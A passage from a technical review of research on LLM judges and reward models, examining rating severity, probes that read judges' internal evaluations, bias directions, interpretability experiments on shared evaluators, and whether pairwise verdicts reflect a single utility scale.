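Differences in severity between judges can be much larger. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) finds that 12 judges of student essays differ in severity by up to 219 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000. In another essay collection, the spread was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%. A judge that is always 100 points too strict can still rank essays perfectly, but we can't compare its scores with another judge's without correcting for severity.

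Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested seven judges with a related model. They made small changes to each prompt, such as typos, extra line breaks and synonyms, and estimated separate thresholds for each version while keeping each answer's quality fixed. No judge met their standards for stability and reliability on all criteria. The estimated gap in quality between the lowest- and highest-rated answers was usually larger for the judges than for people, often about twice as large.

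Choi and colleagues interpret this as judges exaggerating differences in quality. But the gap may also arise because the judges' ratings are more repeatable than people's. When a judge gets nearly identical prompts with random sampling switched off, it will tend to repeat its quirks, and the model's estimates of quality will include whatever stays constant. People disagree with one another, which pulls the estimates for different answers closer together.

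Two sets of ratings can each fit a scale well even when the scales differ greatly. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted one Rasch model to human ratings of 1,600 news summaries and another to the ratings of 17 small open judges. Both models passed the usual checks, and the judges' scale was better at separating the summaries (a reliability of 0.95, compared with 0.86 for the human scale). But the two sets of quality estimates had a correlation of only 0.37. With only the three expert annotators and the seven largest judges, the correlation rose to 0.69.

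These models assigned each summary a single quality value, although the raters scored it separately for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. A single value is a poor description of a summary that is fluent but factually wrong. The errors that remained after accounting for overall quality and severity depended partly on the criterion. The judges' ratings were unusually far from the model's predictions for factual consistency, while people's ratings were harder to predict for coherence.

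Like other behavioural tests, a Rasch fit is weak evidence of an internal scale, because a table of stored ratings with suitable random noise could fit just as well. Cong and colleagues fitted their scale to a panel of 17 judges together, so it need not exist inside any one of them. A stricter test would fit a scale to one judge's ratings and use it to predict how often each answer wins in that judge's comparisons. One extra parameter could allow for different amounts of noise in the two formats. If the predictions failed even after correcting for position bias, the ratings and comparisons could not both be noisy readings of the fitted scale.

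## Do judges hold better evaluations inside than they report?

GPT-5 often gave two answers the same score but picked the better one when it compared them directly, so a judge's ratings can leave out distinctions the judge can make. With open-weight models, researchers can look for those distinctions in the probabilities the judge gives each possible rating and in the activations that produce those probabilities.

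Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) began *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* by measuring how inconsistent and coarse written ratings are. Twelve judges rated preferred and rejected answers to 5,000 prompts, scoring each answer ten times with random sampling. The most consistent judges repeated their own most common rating 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent 40% to 50%. Ratings also bunched near the top of the scale, and some judges averaged between 7 and 8 out of 10 even for rejected answers. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B rated the preferred answer higher in 50.1% of pairs and gave both answers the same rating in 42.5%. A ten-point scale reduced its ties to 27.1%.

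The researchers then derived finer scores in three ways. They averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. They asked the judge whether the answer was good and used the probability of "yes". They also trained linear probes on the judge's activations. The first two methods need no labels because they use only the judge's output.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the weighted average was more accurate than the single most likely rating in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o rated answers from 1 to 9, its most likely ratings tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and the averages picked the better answer in 72% of those ties. With 99 levels, ties rose to 20%. So the judge had distinguished many of these answers, but using only its most likely rating hid the distinction.

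Asking a judge for an explanation before its rating removes much of this detail. It cut the average spread of GPT-4o's rating probabilities by more than half, probably because the reasoning already contained a verdict.

### How a linear probe scores an answer

To train a probe on single answers, researchers:

1. put one question and one answer in a judge prompt and run the judge up to the point where it would write its rating;
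2. record the activations at one layer, a list of several thousand numbers called h;
3. repeat this for many answers with known labels, such as "good" and "bad";
4. find weights w and a constant b that make sigmoid(w·h + b) match the labels, where w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results;
5. test the probe on answers that they held back.

Training the probe doesn't change the judge. The probe gives each answer a single score, w·h + b, so its preferences are transitive by construction. We could train an accurate probe of this kind on a judge that often prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the probe's success doesn't show that the judge's verdicts are transitive.

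Such a probe is in effect a small reward model. A typical reward model also computes its score as a weighted sum of activations, but its training changes the network that produces those activations too.

The table shows how often Girrbach and colleagues' scores picked the preferred answer, averaged over ten sets of pairs. They broke ties between the ten-point ratings at random.

| Judge | Ten-point rating | Weighted average | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
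|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | – |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | – |

The probes helped most where the output probabilities were unusable. Prometheus, a model trained as a judge, did not follow the prompts for the two middle methods, but a probe still worked on its activations. Phi-4's weighted average, which needs no labels, did as well as its probe.

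These averages are more trustworthy than the paper's results for individual benchmarks. The paper lists 90% for a Qwen3 14B probe on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs on which Mukherjee and Sitaram's probes average 55%. It also shows every judge scoring 17 to 23 points higher on JudgeBench with five-point ratings than with ten-point ratings. Some rows may have their columns in a different order, which would not affect the averages.

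Better ranking did not make the distances between scores more accurate. Phi-4's probe scores had a correlation of only 0.46 with reference ratings, compared with 0.59 for the model's own ten-point ratings. The researchers suggest that training the probe on two labels pushes its scores towards the extremes.

They also trained probes without judging the answers themselves, by labelling all strong models' answers good and all weak models' answers bad. Average accuracy stayed within a point of the original probes'. However, a probe trained this way may have learned to recognise the writing of strong models, which isn't necessarily what the judge responds to.

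### Probes on paired prompts

Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, trained probes on comparisons. They showed the judge both answers and completed the verdict for it, once with "Choice 1" and once with "Choice 2". They recorded the activations at that last word, φ₁ and φ₂, and subtracted the average of each over all pairs. This removes whatever always differs between writing "1" and writing "2". The probe is then

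P(answer 1 is better) = sigmoid(w·(φ₁ − φ₂)).

The two prompts differ only in the verdict, so most of what they share cancels out. The remaining difference should include how well each verdict fits the judge's evaluation of the answers.

The researchers either fitted w to human labels or, without labels, took the direction along which the differences vary most. The second method relies on the assumption that agreement with the judge's view is the most prominent difference between the two completed prompts. It also doesn't show which end of the direction means "better".

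The construction of a paired probe does not guarantee that its preferences are transitive. Both φ₁ and φ₂ come from a prompt that contains both answers, so an answer's vector can change depending on which answer it is compared with.

This differs from reading each answer separately and training a probe on the difference. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) points out that such a probe scores each answer and subtracts one score from the other, because w·(h_A − h_B) = w·h_A − w·h_B. It therefore can't show whether preference belongs to single answers or exists only in the comparison. In that study, a linear probe picked the preferred reply in about 61% of held-out pairs.

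Maiya and colleagues tested four model families, from 0.5 to 123 billion parameters, on six datasets of text quality and common sense. For every model except the smallest, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the label-free probes agreed with people better than the judges' order-averaged verdicts did. Probes trained on 5,000 labels did better still, and beat versions of Gemma 2 fine-tuned on the same number of examples.

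The label-free probes also transferred well between datasets. For Llama 3.1 70B, they had an F1 score (which balances false alarms against misses) of 0.76 on news summaries, whichever other dataset they were built from, while the labelled probes scored between 0.58 and 0.77. Most of the label-free probes' directions were similar to one another, but the labelled probes' directions were nearly unrelated.

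That is some evidence for a shared signal that did not come from human labels. Comparing the probes' scores on the same pairs would be more informative than comparing their weights, because two probes with very different weights can give similar scores.

### When the probe is right and the verdict is wrong

Mukherjee and Sitaram made the largest comparison between verdicts and probes, using 50 open-weight judges and eight sets of human-labelled pairs. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer is deliberately the more polished one, the judges' verdicts, averaged over both answer orders, matched the human labels 45.6% of the time, which is below chance. The median judge reached 89% on the easy part. A probe on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%.

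Much of this gap could come from length, because always choosing the shorter answer scores 0.799. A probe could also succeed by reversing the judge's own evaluation. Suppose a judge internally scores answers only on polish. On this benchmark the more polished answer is the worse one, so a probe trained on human labels would give that internal score a negative weight and perform well, even though the judge held no better evaluation than the one it reported.

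To control for this, the researchers removed everything that nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, could linearly predict. The probe still reached 0.686, compared with 0.507 when they shuffled the labels. On a subset balanced for length, the probe scored 0.684 and the verdicts scored 0.482. The activations therefore contain information about quality beyond those nine features. But 0.686 could overstate or understate how much, because the nine features may miss some kinds of polish, and removing length also removes any real quality that goes with it.

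The next table compares the probe with order-averaged verdicts on all eight sets. The length column shows how well a classifier given only the answers' lengths predicts the human label.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict | Probe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.684 | 0.907 | +0.223 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.456 | 0.846 | +0.390 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.815 | 0.879 | +0.064 |
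| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.697 | 0.756 | +0.059 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.616 | 0.631 | +0.015 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.545 | 0.548 | +0.003 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.608 | 0.647 | +0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.582 | 0.555 | −0.027 |

Outside the first two rows, the average gain is about 0.03. The paper's headline average of 0.12 is larger partly because the paper compares a simpler probe with verdicts from a single order. Some of that larger gain can be had without labels by averaging verdicts across orders.

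The gain was larger on benchmarks where length predicted the label better, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Mukherjee and Sitaram conclude that probes help when surface features mislead the judge's output. The pattern could also arise because probes trained on labels gain most where there is an easy rule to learn. On LLMBar, the controls show that this doesn't fully explain the gain.

Probes applied to a new benchmark without labels from it beat the judge's stated verdict on only one of the eight benchmarks, though pooling the training data gave an average gain of 0.03. Probes that read a general representation of quality should have transferred better.

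The probes were still useful for labelling training data. The researchers used DPO to train a small model on LLMBar pairs labelled by one judge's verdicts, by its probe or by people. Agreement with held-out human labels was 0.463 after training on the verdicts, 0.787 after training on the probe's labels and 0.825 after training on human labels. On RewardBench 2, probe labels added at most 0.029.

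### Does the gap exist for single answers?

Mukherjee and Sitaram expected probes to have no advantage over reported scores when judges rate one answer at a time, because there is no second answer that could win on length or position. They found no advantage on two sets of human rubric scores in Indian languages. This is weak evidence that the gap disappears, because the judges' reported scores were almost uncorrelated with the human ones (−0.006 and 0.013), and each set had only 80 human scores, which left the probes little to learn from.

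*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, in which Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 rated 1,600 news summaries on four criteria. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to represent the models' activations as a small number of active features, then trained probes on the features that tracked expert ratings. In seven of eight cases, the probes agreed with the experts better than the models' reported scores did.

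The difference in agreement between reported scores and probes was largest for fluency. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was −0.419 for Gemma's reported scores and 0.558 for its probe. For Qwen, the figures were −0.106 and 0.600.

Most of that difference came from how the experts used the rating scale. They gave about 91% of summaries a 4 or 5 for fluency, a pattern that a probe can learn from its training labels. Haldar and colleagues checked this by training a second predictor on the same labels, using only the judge's probabilities for the five ratings. It reached 0.380 for Gemma and 0.392 for Qwen, closing 82% and 71% of the gap. The remaining gap, about 0.2 for each model, is better evidence that the activations contained information that the output did not.

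### Switching off the biases

Probes can't show what a judge's verdict depends on, so Mukherjee and Sitaram also intervened on 41 of the judges. They copied activations from a run with the two answers swapped into the original run, just before the verdict. In the median judge, this first flipped most verdicts 58% of the way through the network. Applying the model's own output step to earlier layers revealed the verdict only from 91% of the way through.

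The depths are approximate because the researchers tried only ten depths and 8 to 12 pairs per judge. The result shows that the middle layers already carry enough information to determine the verdict, but that information could just as well be a finished choice as a score for each answer.

Position bias depended partly on a few attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text. Switching off the most important heads reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the bias by 51% on others.

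The researchers found a direction in the activations that tracked length. Removing it changed their measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11. Steering along the bias directions flipped about 67% of verdicts, so these signals influence the output.

However, removing the length direction did not change the judges' agreement with people. If length bias alone had been masking a sound evaluation, agreement should have improved. Other surface features may also have been masking it, or the later layers may never have used the information the probe found.

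### Whose evaluation does the probe find?

A probe trained on human labels may find information that the judge holds but doesn't use in its evaluation. For example, a judge's activations might encode that an answer has five items when the question asked for three. If people mark such answers down, the probe will learn to do so too, even if the judge gives the mismatch no weight.

Maiya and colleagues' own experiment supports this objection. They removed the probe's direction from the activations at the last word of the prompt, in every layer, and then asked five judges to compare MT-Bench answers as usual. The judges' F1 scores changed by between −0.01 and +0.03, whether or not the probe was trained with labels. The researchers take this as evidence that judges don't use these directions.

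This evidence isn't conclusive, because other directions could carry the same information. The probes' training prompts also already contained the verdict, so the probes may have captured how the model reacts to a stated verdict, which could differ from how it reaches one.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar separation when models chose between "True" and "False". It ranked features of the activations by how much a probe relied on them and by how strongly they affected the model's choice. Changing the features that mattered only to the probe altered the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour. Other features affected both, so a probe can pick up a mixture of features that influence the model's choice and features that don't.

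The objection is much weaker against scores that need no human labels. A judge's rating probabilities are its own output, and the average rating weighted by those probabilities often breaks ties correctly. This is good evidence that judges hold a finer evaluation than they report. The evidence that they hold a better evaluation that contradicts their verdict is much weaker, because it depends on probes trained with labels and is strongest on benchmarks built to mislead judges.

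### Predicting the judge instead of people

A better test would train the probe on the judge's own comparisons. Researchers could show the judge each answer alone and record the judge's activations, h. They would then have the judge compare pairs of these answers, A and B, in both orders, and average the two log-odds that it prefers A. Finally, they would choose w so that w·(h_A − h_B) predicts these averages, and test it on answers to new questions.

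Adversarial LLMBar would be especially informative because, on pairs the judge gets wrong, a probe that reads the judge's own evaluation should predict the judge's mistaken choice, while a probe trained on human labels should disagree with the judge.

No set of scores can predict the cyclic part of a judge's preferences, so the probe should be compared with scores fitted directly to the judge's choices. If the probe predicts almost as well as those scores, the judge's activations on a single answer contain nearly everything that a scale could capture about its comparisons.

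A poor result would be harder to interpret. The verdict might depend on features that matter only when two answers appear together, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that low accuracy can also mean a probe is too simple to extract the information.

As controls, researchers should also train one probe of the same kind on another model's activations and another on length and formatting alone. If either predicted the judge's choices as well as the original probe, the original might have found only features that most models rate highly.

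Existing studies have carried out parts of this test. Gilg and colleagues used activations from prompts containing a single task to predict utilities fitted to the same model's choices between tasks. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) trained a probe at the end of each option in a multiple-choice question to predict which option the model would select. Those questions have right answers, though, and the model reads each option after the first with the earlier ones already in its context.

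Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, trained probes to predict, from a judge's activations just before its verdict, whether the verdict would reverse if the two answers swapped places. Given one pair of answers whose verdict reversed and one whose verdict didn't, the probe rated the first as more likely to reverse 85% of the time for Qwen3 8B and 62% for Llama 3.1 8B. A predictor combining the judge's stated confidence, verdict probabilities, answer lengths and the choice itself did so 78% of the time for Qwen and 51% for Llama.

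These results are consistent with a judge that has a score for each answer and a constant position bias, because a probe that detected the gap between the scores would predict reversals. But the prompts contained both answers, so the probes could be detecting how hard the comparison is, even if the judge has no score for either answer.

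## Does one internal signal drive judgments across formats and tasks?

If a judge has a single evaluation of an answer, that evaluation should determine its rating, its yes-or-no label and its choice between two answers. Probes alone can't show whether one evaluation determines all three, so researchers have to trace how the model reaches a verdict and then intervene in that process.

Feldhus and colleagues did this for ratings and labels in five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models rated the grammar of a sentence, the consistency of one statement with another, the similarity of two sentences, the positivity of a customer review and the helpfulness of an answer from RewardBench. For each task, the models also responded to a parallel prompt by giving the same material a label such as "Yes" or "No".

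### Tracing the connections behind a rating

A language model consists mainly of attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small networks that process the activations at each position in the text. The output of each part feeds into later parts. For the grammar task in Gemma 3 12B, this gives about 1.46 million connections. To find the ones that matter, the researchers:

1. paired inputs of equal length that deserve opposite ratings, such as a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence;
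2. ran the model on both and calculated the expected (probability-weighted) rating for each;
3. multiplied the difference in each sender's output between the two runs by the sensitivity of the expected rating to a small change at the receiver;
4. ranked the connections by the result.

The third step gives only an estimate, so they checked it by running the model on one input of a pair and replacing the values on the top-ranked connections with those from the other input. If the expected ratings were 1.5 and 4.5, for example, and the replacement raised the first to 4.2, those connections would account for 90% of the gap.

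In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the gap, while randomly chosen connections recovered almost none. The exceptions were Gemma 3 12B on helpfulness and reviews, where recovery stayed near zero, and Llama 3.1 8B on consistency and reviews, where it was slow or partial.

A small set of connections can transmit a judgment without encoding a score that other formats could use. In Gemma 3 27B, five connections, mostly in late layers, were enough to recover the helpfulness rating. Connections that late may only pass on a rating the model has already formed.

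### One evaluation, two outputs

Feldhus and colleagues compared the connections that produce ratings with those that produce labels, to separate judging from answering in a particular format. They call the shared part the "latent evaluator" and the remaining parts "task formatters". On the grammar task, Gemma 3 12B used 17 attention heads, of which three served both formats, nine served only ratings and five served only labels. In that model, any two tasks also shared about half or more of their components.

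This arrangement could produce conflicting answers even when the underlying evaluation is stable. Suppose the rating formatter turns any internal value between −0.5 and 0.5 into a 3, while the label formatter outputs "Yes" only for values above 1. A value of 0.4 then produces a 3 out of 5 and a "No", the combination that Gemma 3 12B gave for the two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. These two answers hardly conflict, though, because 3 is the middle of the scale.

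Reversals, where one pair of sentences gets a 4 and a "No" while another gets a 2 and a "Yes", would be harder to explain. If one value drives both formats and a higher value never lowers either output, every label above some rating should be "Yes" and every label below it "No", apart from noise. Counting reversals would show how much of the inconsistency different cutoffs can explain.

The researchers tested the shared part by moving its activations between formats. They recorded the activations while the model gave a high rating, then pasted them into a label prompt that the model would otherwise have answered with a negative label. The table shows how often the label became positive. Asterisks mark results from 26 or fewer pairs.

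| Model | Grammar | Consistency | Similarity | Reviews | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100%* | 99% | 100% | 66% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92%* | 4% | 5% | 31% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25%* | 4% | – | 0% | 22%* |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15% | 4% | 50% | 0% | 8%* |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 1% | 97% | 1% | 5%* |

The transfer worked almost perfectly in Qwen2.5 7B, but it changed fewer than 10% of labels in 11 of the 24 combinations. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the formatters. They argue, for example, that the transferred signal gets split among the consistency task's three possible labels. They acknowledge that the shared parts may instead carry a different pattern in each format, which would mean that the evaluation is not fully shared.

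The successful transfers are also ambiguous, because the pasted activations may contain information about the highly rated text, and later layers could compute the label anew from that information. Transfers in the opposite direction, from a confident "Yes" to a rating prompt, usually raised the expected rating slightly. However, in all but two combinations, they made 4 or 5 the most likely rating in fewer than 7% of pairs.

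### Is there a single judgment direction?

Feldhus and colleagues also argue that the shared evaluation lies along one dimension. They averaged the difference in activations between highly and poorly rated inputs on one task, then added twice that difference while the model worked on another task. In Qwen2.5 7B, adding the difference from the grammar task raised the average consistency rating from 2.75 to 4.94. Similar transfers worked in the other four models, though less strongly in Gemma 3 12B. Adding random vectors of the same size in that model lowered ratings.

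This is good evidence of a direction that works across tasks, but all of these prompts asked for a number from 1 to 5, so the direction could mean "write a high number" rather than "this is good". Adding a direction taken from yes-or-no prompts to rating prompts helps distinguish the two, but this transfer failed. The average similarity rating fell from 2.86 to 2.08 in Qwen2.5 7B and from 3.71 to 3.70 in Gemma 3 27B. The largest rise in any model was 0.43.

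The researchers also attribute this failure to the formatters. But if the shared parts contain a value that both formats use, raising it there should raise the rating, because the rating formatter comes later and receives the changed value. The result is therefore evidence against a single direction for both formats, unless the averaging failed to find the right direction in the yes-or-no prompts.

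They also trained a one-dimensional readout at a single attention head on the model's own ratings instead of human labels. On RewardBench, its correlation with the human labels ranged from 0.30 to 0.54 across the five models. The model's probability-weighted rating correlated more strongly with those labels in four of the five, so the readout mostly recovers an evaluation that the output probabilities already show.

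### Switching off the shared part

If the shared part specialises in judging, switching it off should ruin judgments but leave factual knowledge mostly intact. Feldhus and colleagues set the shared part's components to zero, tested the models on factual questions, and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random components.

In Qwen2.5 7B, removing the shared part lowered accuracy on clinical questions from 78% to 48%, while removing random components lowered it to 20%. This knowledge therefore depends less on the shared part than on typical components, but still depends on it substantially. In Gemma 3 27B, the shared part had only three components, and removing either those or three random ones barely changed accuracy, so the comparison is uninformative there.

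Gemma 3 12B was the clear exception. Its clinical accuracy fell from 79% to 18%, compared with 56% when random components were removed. Switching off its three shared attention heads lowered its accuracy by 14 to 18 points on each of three subjects, while switching off three random heads made no difference. Researchers therefore can't isolate the evaluation by removing those components. The model could still rely on a single evaluation, because a judge needs knowledge to tell whether an answer is right.

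The effect on judgments comes from a different intervention, in which the researchers replaced the shared connections' values with values from the input that deserved the opposite rating. The ratings collapsed, but this was likely because the researchers had selected those connections on the basis that such replacements should change the rating. A fairer test would set the same components to zero for both judgments and factual questions, and compare each result with the effect of random removals.

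### Where fine-tuned judges form a rating

In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) also found a division between early and late processing in Themis and Prometheus, two models trained as judges. They inserted eight kinds of error into news summaries, including misspellings, wrong tenses, swapped names and reversed meanings. They then restored activations from the original summary, one place at a time, to see which ones brought back the original rating.

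Early layers registered the error at the altered word. In Themis, attention in layers 13 to 15 carried the information to the last position in the prompt, whatever the type of error, and later MLPs turned it into a rating. When the researchers applied each model's output step to earlier layers, the rating first appeared at about layer 26 of 32 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus. The base model behind Themis routed the information in much the same way, and its rating appeared at layer 28, so training it as a judge mostly adjusted an existing process.

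We would expect spelling and factual errors to take a common route if the judge combined them into one score, but several separate signals could also travel through the same layers. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could find a misspelled summary and a factually wrong one with the same rating, then swap their activations just after the errors reach the last position. If those activations contain only an overall score, the swap should leave the rating unchanged, even when the prompt asks only about spelling. A judge that keeps the two kinds of error separate would answer the spelling question differently after the swap.

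### Do biases change the same score?

Another way to look for a common score is to test how irrelevant cues change judgments. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (July 2026), Xu, Li and colleagues had seven judges score answers from 1 to 10 with and without seven kinds of cue, such as a claim about who wrote the answer. Negative cues lowered the average score by 0.36 for GPT-4.1 and by up to 0.94 for the other judges. In Llama 3.1 8B, a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered the score by 1.56 points. A note that 92% had found it helpful also lowered the score, by about half a point.

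In three open models, the researchers looked for a direction in the activations for each bias. Adding the direction to the activations for an answer without the cue reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it from those for an answer with the cue brought the score back near its original level. Random directions of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect.

They also steered with the direction for a different bias. This shifted scores 2 to 2.5 times less than the matching direction, but 2.8 to 4.5 times more than a random one. They conclude that the biases don't share a single score direction but aren't entirely separate either. Both findings are compatible with bias-specific signals that later feed into one score.

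Part of the overlap may come from how Xu, Li and colleagues chose their examples. They estimated each direction from answers whose scores had moved by at least two points, so the direction should capture the lower score as well as the cue. For the reviewers' note, they steered at layer 31 of 32, where the judge's rating is probably almost fixed. They claim only that these directions are sufficient to change scores, not that judges normally use them.

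### The built-in direction of a reward model

An ordinary reward model applies fixed output weights to its final activations to get the score, so researchers don't need to search for a score direction. Apart from a rescaling step, the final activations are a sum of contributions from every layer, so the score can be split by layer too. How the earlier layers produce the score is still an open question.

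*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) applied this analysis to about 695 RewardBench pairs in each of two reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM. Applying the output weights to earlier layers shows how the score gap between the preferred and rejected answers develops. In Skywork, the gap reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the network for helpfulness, safety and correctness alike. In ArmoRM, it reached half its final size between 64% and 78% of the way through, and that point varied more from pair to pair.

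These depths don't show when the model evaluates an answer, because an earlier layer could represent quality along another direction, which a late layer then converts into the direction of the output weights. For the same reason, the late appearance of ratings in Themis and Prometheus doesn't show when those models evaluate an answer.

The size of a component's contribution also did not predict the effect of swapping its activations between the two answers, which Nadaf tested with only one pair of answers for each quality. Across the 64 components, the average rank correlation was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last MLP contributed most to the score, at 5.6 points, but swapping its activations had almost no effect. Swapping the first MLP's activations changed the score by 30 points.

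Nadaf suggests that parallel routes compensate for changes to late components, but this can't explain the result for the last MLP, which has no later layers to compensate for it. The last MLP may instead add about the same amount to both answers' scores, which would barely change the gap between them. Exchanging activations at the first MLP has a large effect, but such an early change disrupts how the model processes the whole text, so the effect isn't evidence that the first MLP evaluates quality.

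In another experiment, steering Skywork toward "agreement" raised its score linearly, by about one point per unit. But for all six concepts tested, the slope was 2.8 to 2.9 times the concept's alignment with the output weights. This would happen if the added direction reached the output almost unchanged, so the linear increase is little evidence of how the model evaluates answers. Steering toward confidence and toward hedging raised the score by similar amounts, although the two are nearly opposites, which suggests that the concept directions had something else in common.

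### Choosing between tasks

All of the studies of judges and reward models described above concern the evaluation of single answers. Gilg and colleagues studied choices between two options, but the options were tasks for the model to carry out rather than answers. Their probes predicted the utilities of 6,000 tasks, from maths problems to harmful requests.

The correlation on unseen tasks was 0.867 in Gemma 3 27B and 0.943 in Qwen 3.5 122B. When the researchers held back whole topics, it fell only to 0.834 and 0.872. A control probe of the same kind, trained on a separate text-embedding model, did worse. The original probes had therefore found more than the general text features that any good language model would represent.

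Steering along the probe's direction moved the probability that Gemma chose a given option from about 0.01 to about 0.99, while a random direction had no effect. In Qwen, where the probe was more accurate, steering moved this probability by at most 17 percentage points, even at 40 times the initial strength. The Qwen test was a pilot with ten pairs, and Qwen's design, which sends different inputs through different parts of the network, may make steering harder.

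When the researchers removed the direction from Gemma's activations, 98% to 99% of its choices stayed the same. They suggest that the model spreads information about utility over many directions, which fits their finding that new probes could still predict utilities after they removed the original direction. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that the direction can influence choices, but not that the model normally relies on it.

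### A scale that changes with the context

When Gemma took on the evil persona, its probe went from scoring harmful responses 4.52 points below harmless ones on average to scoring them 1.15 points above. The probe on the text-embedding model still scored harmful responses below harmless ones. Smaller prompt changes, such as adding "You adore cheese", also shifted the Gemma probe's scores for the relevant tasks, and these shifts had a correlation of about 0.95 with changes in Gemma's choices.

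The different roles partly share one direction. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, yet the probe trained on the assistant weakly predicted them, with a correlation of +0.24. This shared direction may not persist after fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen to be sadistic, probes transferred between the original and fine-tuned models with correlations of only −0.10 and +0.05.

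A scale that depends on context can still be a latent utility scale for a fixed judge prompt. If every comparison uses the same instructions and role, the judge can have one value per answer, with preference cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A) arising only from noise. Pooling comparisons made under different prompts can produce cycles even without noise, since an answer's value may differ between prompts. Context dependence is also part of ArmoRM's design, which combines 19 separate scores with weights that depend on the question. Answers to the same question therefore share a scale, but a point may reflect different qualities for different questions.

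A latent utility scale requires each answer's value to stay the same whatever it is compared with. In a pairwise judgment, the other answer is part of the context, so it can affect that value. Suppose B is always worth 1 and C is always worth 0.5, while A is worth 2 next to B but 0 next to C. The judge then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, even though it subtracts one answer's value from the other's each time.

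### Does a judge subtract one value from another?

The simplest internal account of a pairwise judgment is that the judge computes a value for each answer and subtracts. With A first in the prompt, the log-odds of preferring it would be

k(v_A − v_B) + g,

where v_A and v_B are the internal values, k converts them into log-odds, and g is the position bias.

None of the experiments above tests this directly in a judge. Feldhus and colleagues' helpfulness prompts show one answer at a time. Mukherjee and Sitaram swapped activations in judges that compared answers, but could not tell whether the middle layers contained two scores or a finished choice.

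Gilg and colleagues come closest, with an experiment on choices between tasks. They ran Gemma on the same two tasks in both orders and copied activations from one run to the other at the marker that ends the user's message. This reversed 57% of choices. Copying a single layer's activations worked mainly between layers 27 and 34, while steering activations on the tasks' text worked between layers 17 and 26. The model therefore seems to evaluate the tasks, then form its choice at the end of the message.

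In a smaller set of cases, the copied activations reversed 84% of choices when the tasks were the same and 31% when the researchers had replaced both tasks with unrelated ones. So the activations at the end of the message contained information about the preferred position as well as the preferred task. The model had formed a choice by then, but the experiment doesn't show whether it did so by subtracting one task's value from the other's.

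The steering results fit subtraction only partly. In pairs of harmless tasks, lowering the signal for one task could control the choice, but raising it had very little effect. Under the formula, equal steps up and down should shift the log-odds by equal amounts in opposite directions. The researchers suggest that the model already values most harmless tasks highly. This explanation would require an upper limit on the scale, which the formula does not include.

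A direct test would start with a probe for each answer's value, trained on answers the judge reads alone. Researchers would locate the same signal in the pairwise prompt and change it there. The formula makes several predictions:

- Raising both values by the same amount leaves the verdict unchanged.
- Raising A's value has the same effect on the log-odds as lowering B's by the same amount.
- Replacing A's value with that of a third answer, C, shifts the log-odds by k(v_C − v_A), whichever answer A is up against.
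- Setting both values to the same number leaves only the position bias.

For example, suppose A, B and C have values of 1.5, 1 and 0, with k equal to 1 and no position bias. The judge then prefers A to B 62% of the time. If researchers replace A's internal value with C's but leave A's text in the prompt, that rate should fall to 27%. The replacement values should come from real answers, to reduce the risk that the edit changes the verdict through a mechanism the judge doesn't normally use.

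The third prediction helps distinguish subtraction from comparing the answers one quality at a time. A judge using the second method might compare accuracy with accuracy and clarity with clarity, then add up the differences. If it only adds them, its choices will fit a utility scale perfectly, because the sum of the differences equals the difference between the answers' totals. But it would never compute either total, so there would be no single value to replace. If it ignores small differences on some qualities, as Tversky's employer did with IQ scores, it can also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

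To test whether an answer's value depends on the comparison, researchers can put the same answer second after many different first answers and measure how much its value changes. The answer has to come second because these models read in order, so activations on the second answer's text can depend on the first answer, but not the reverse. The judge could still re-evaluate the first answer when it forms its verdict, so researchers also need to repeat the measurement at the end of the prompt.

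## What does a reward model learn from judgments that fit no single scale?

Developers usually see only a judge's verdicts, not how it reached them. When they train a reward model on those verdicts, the model has to give every answer one score, even if the judge had no such score.

### Matching the number of wins

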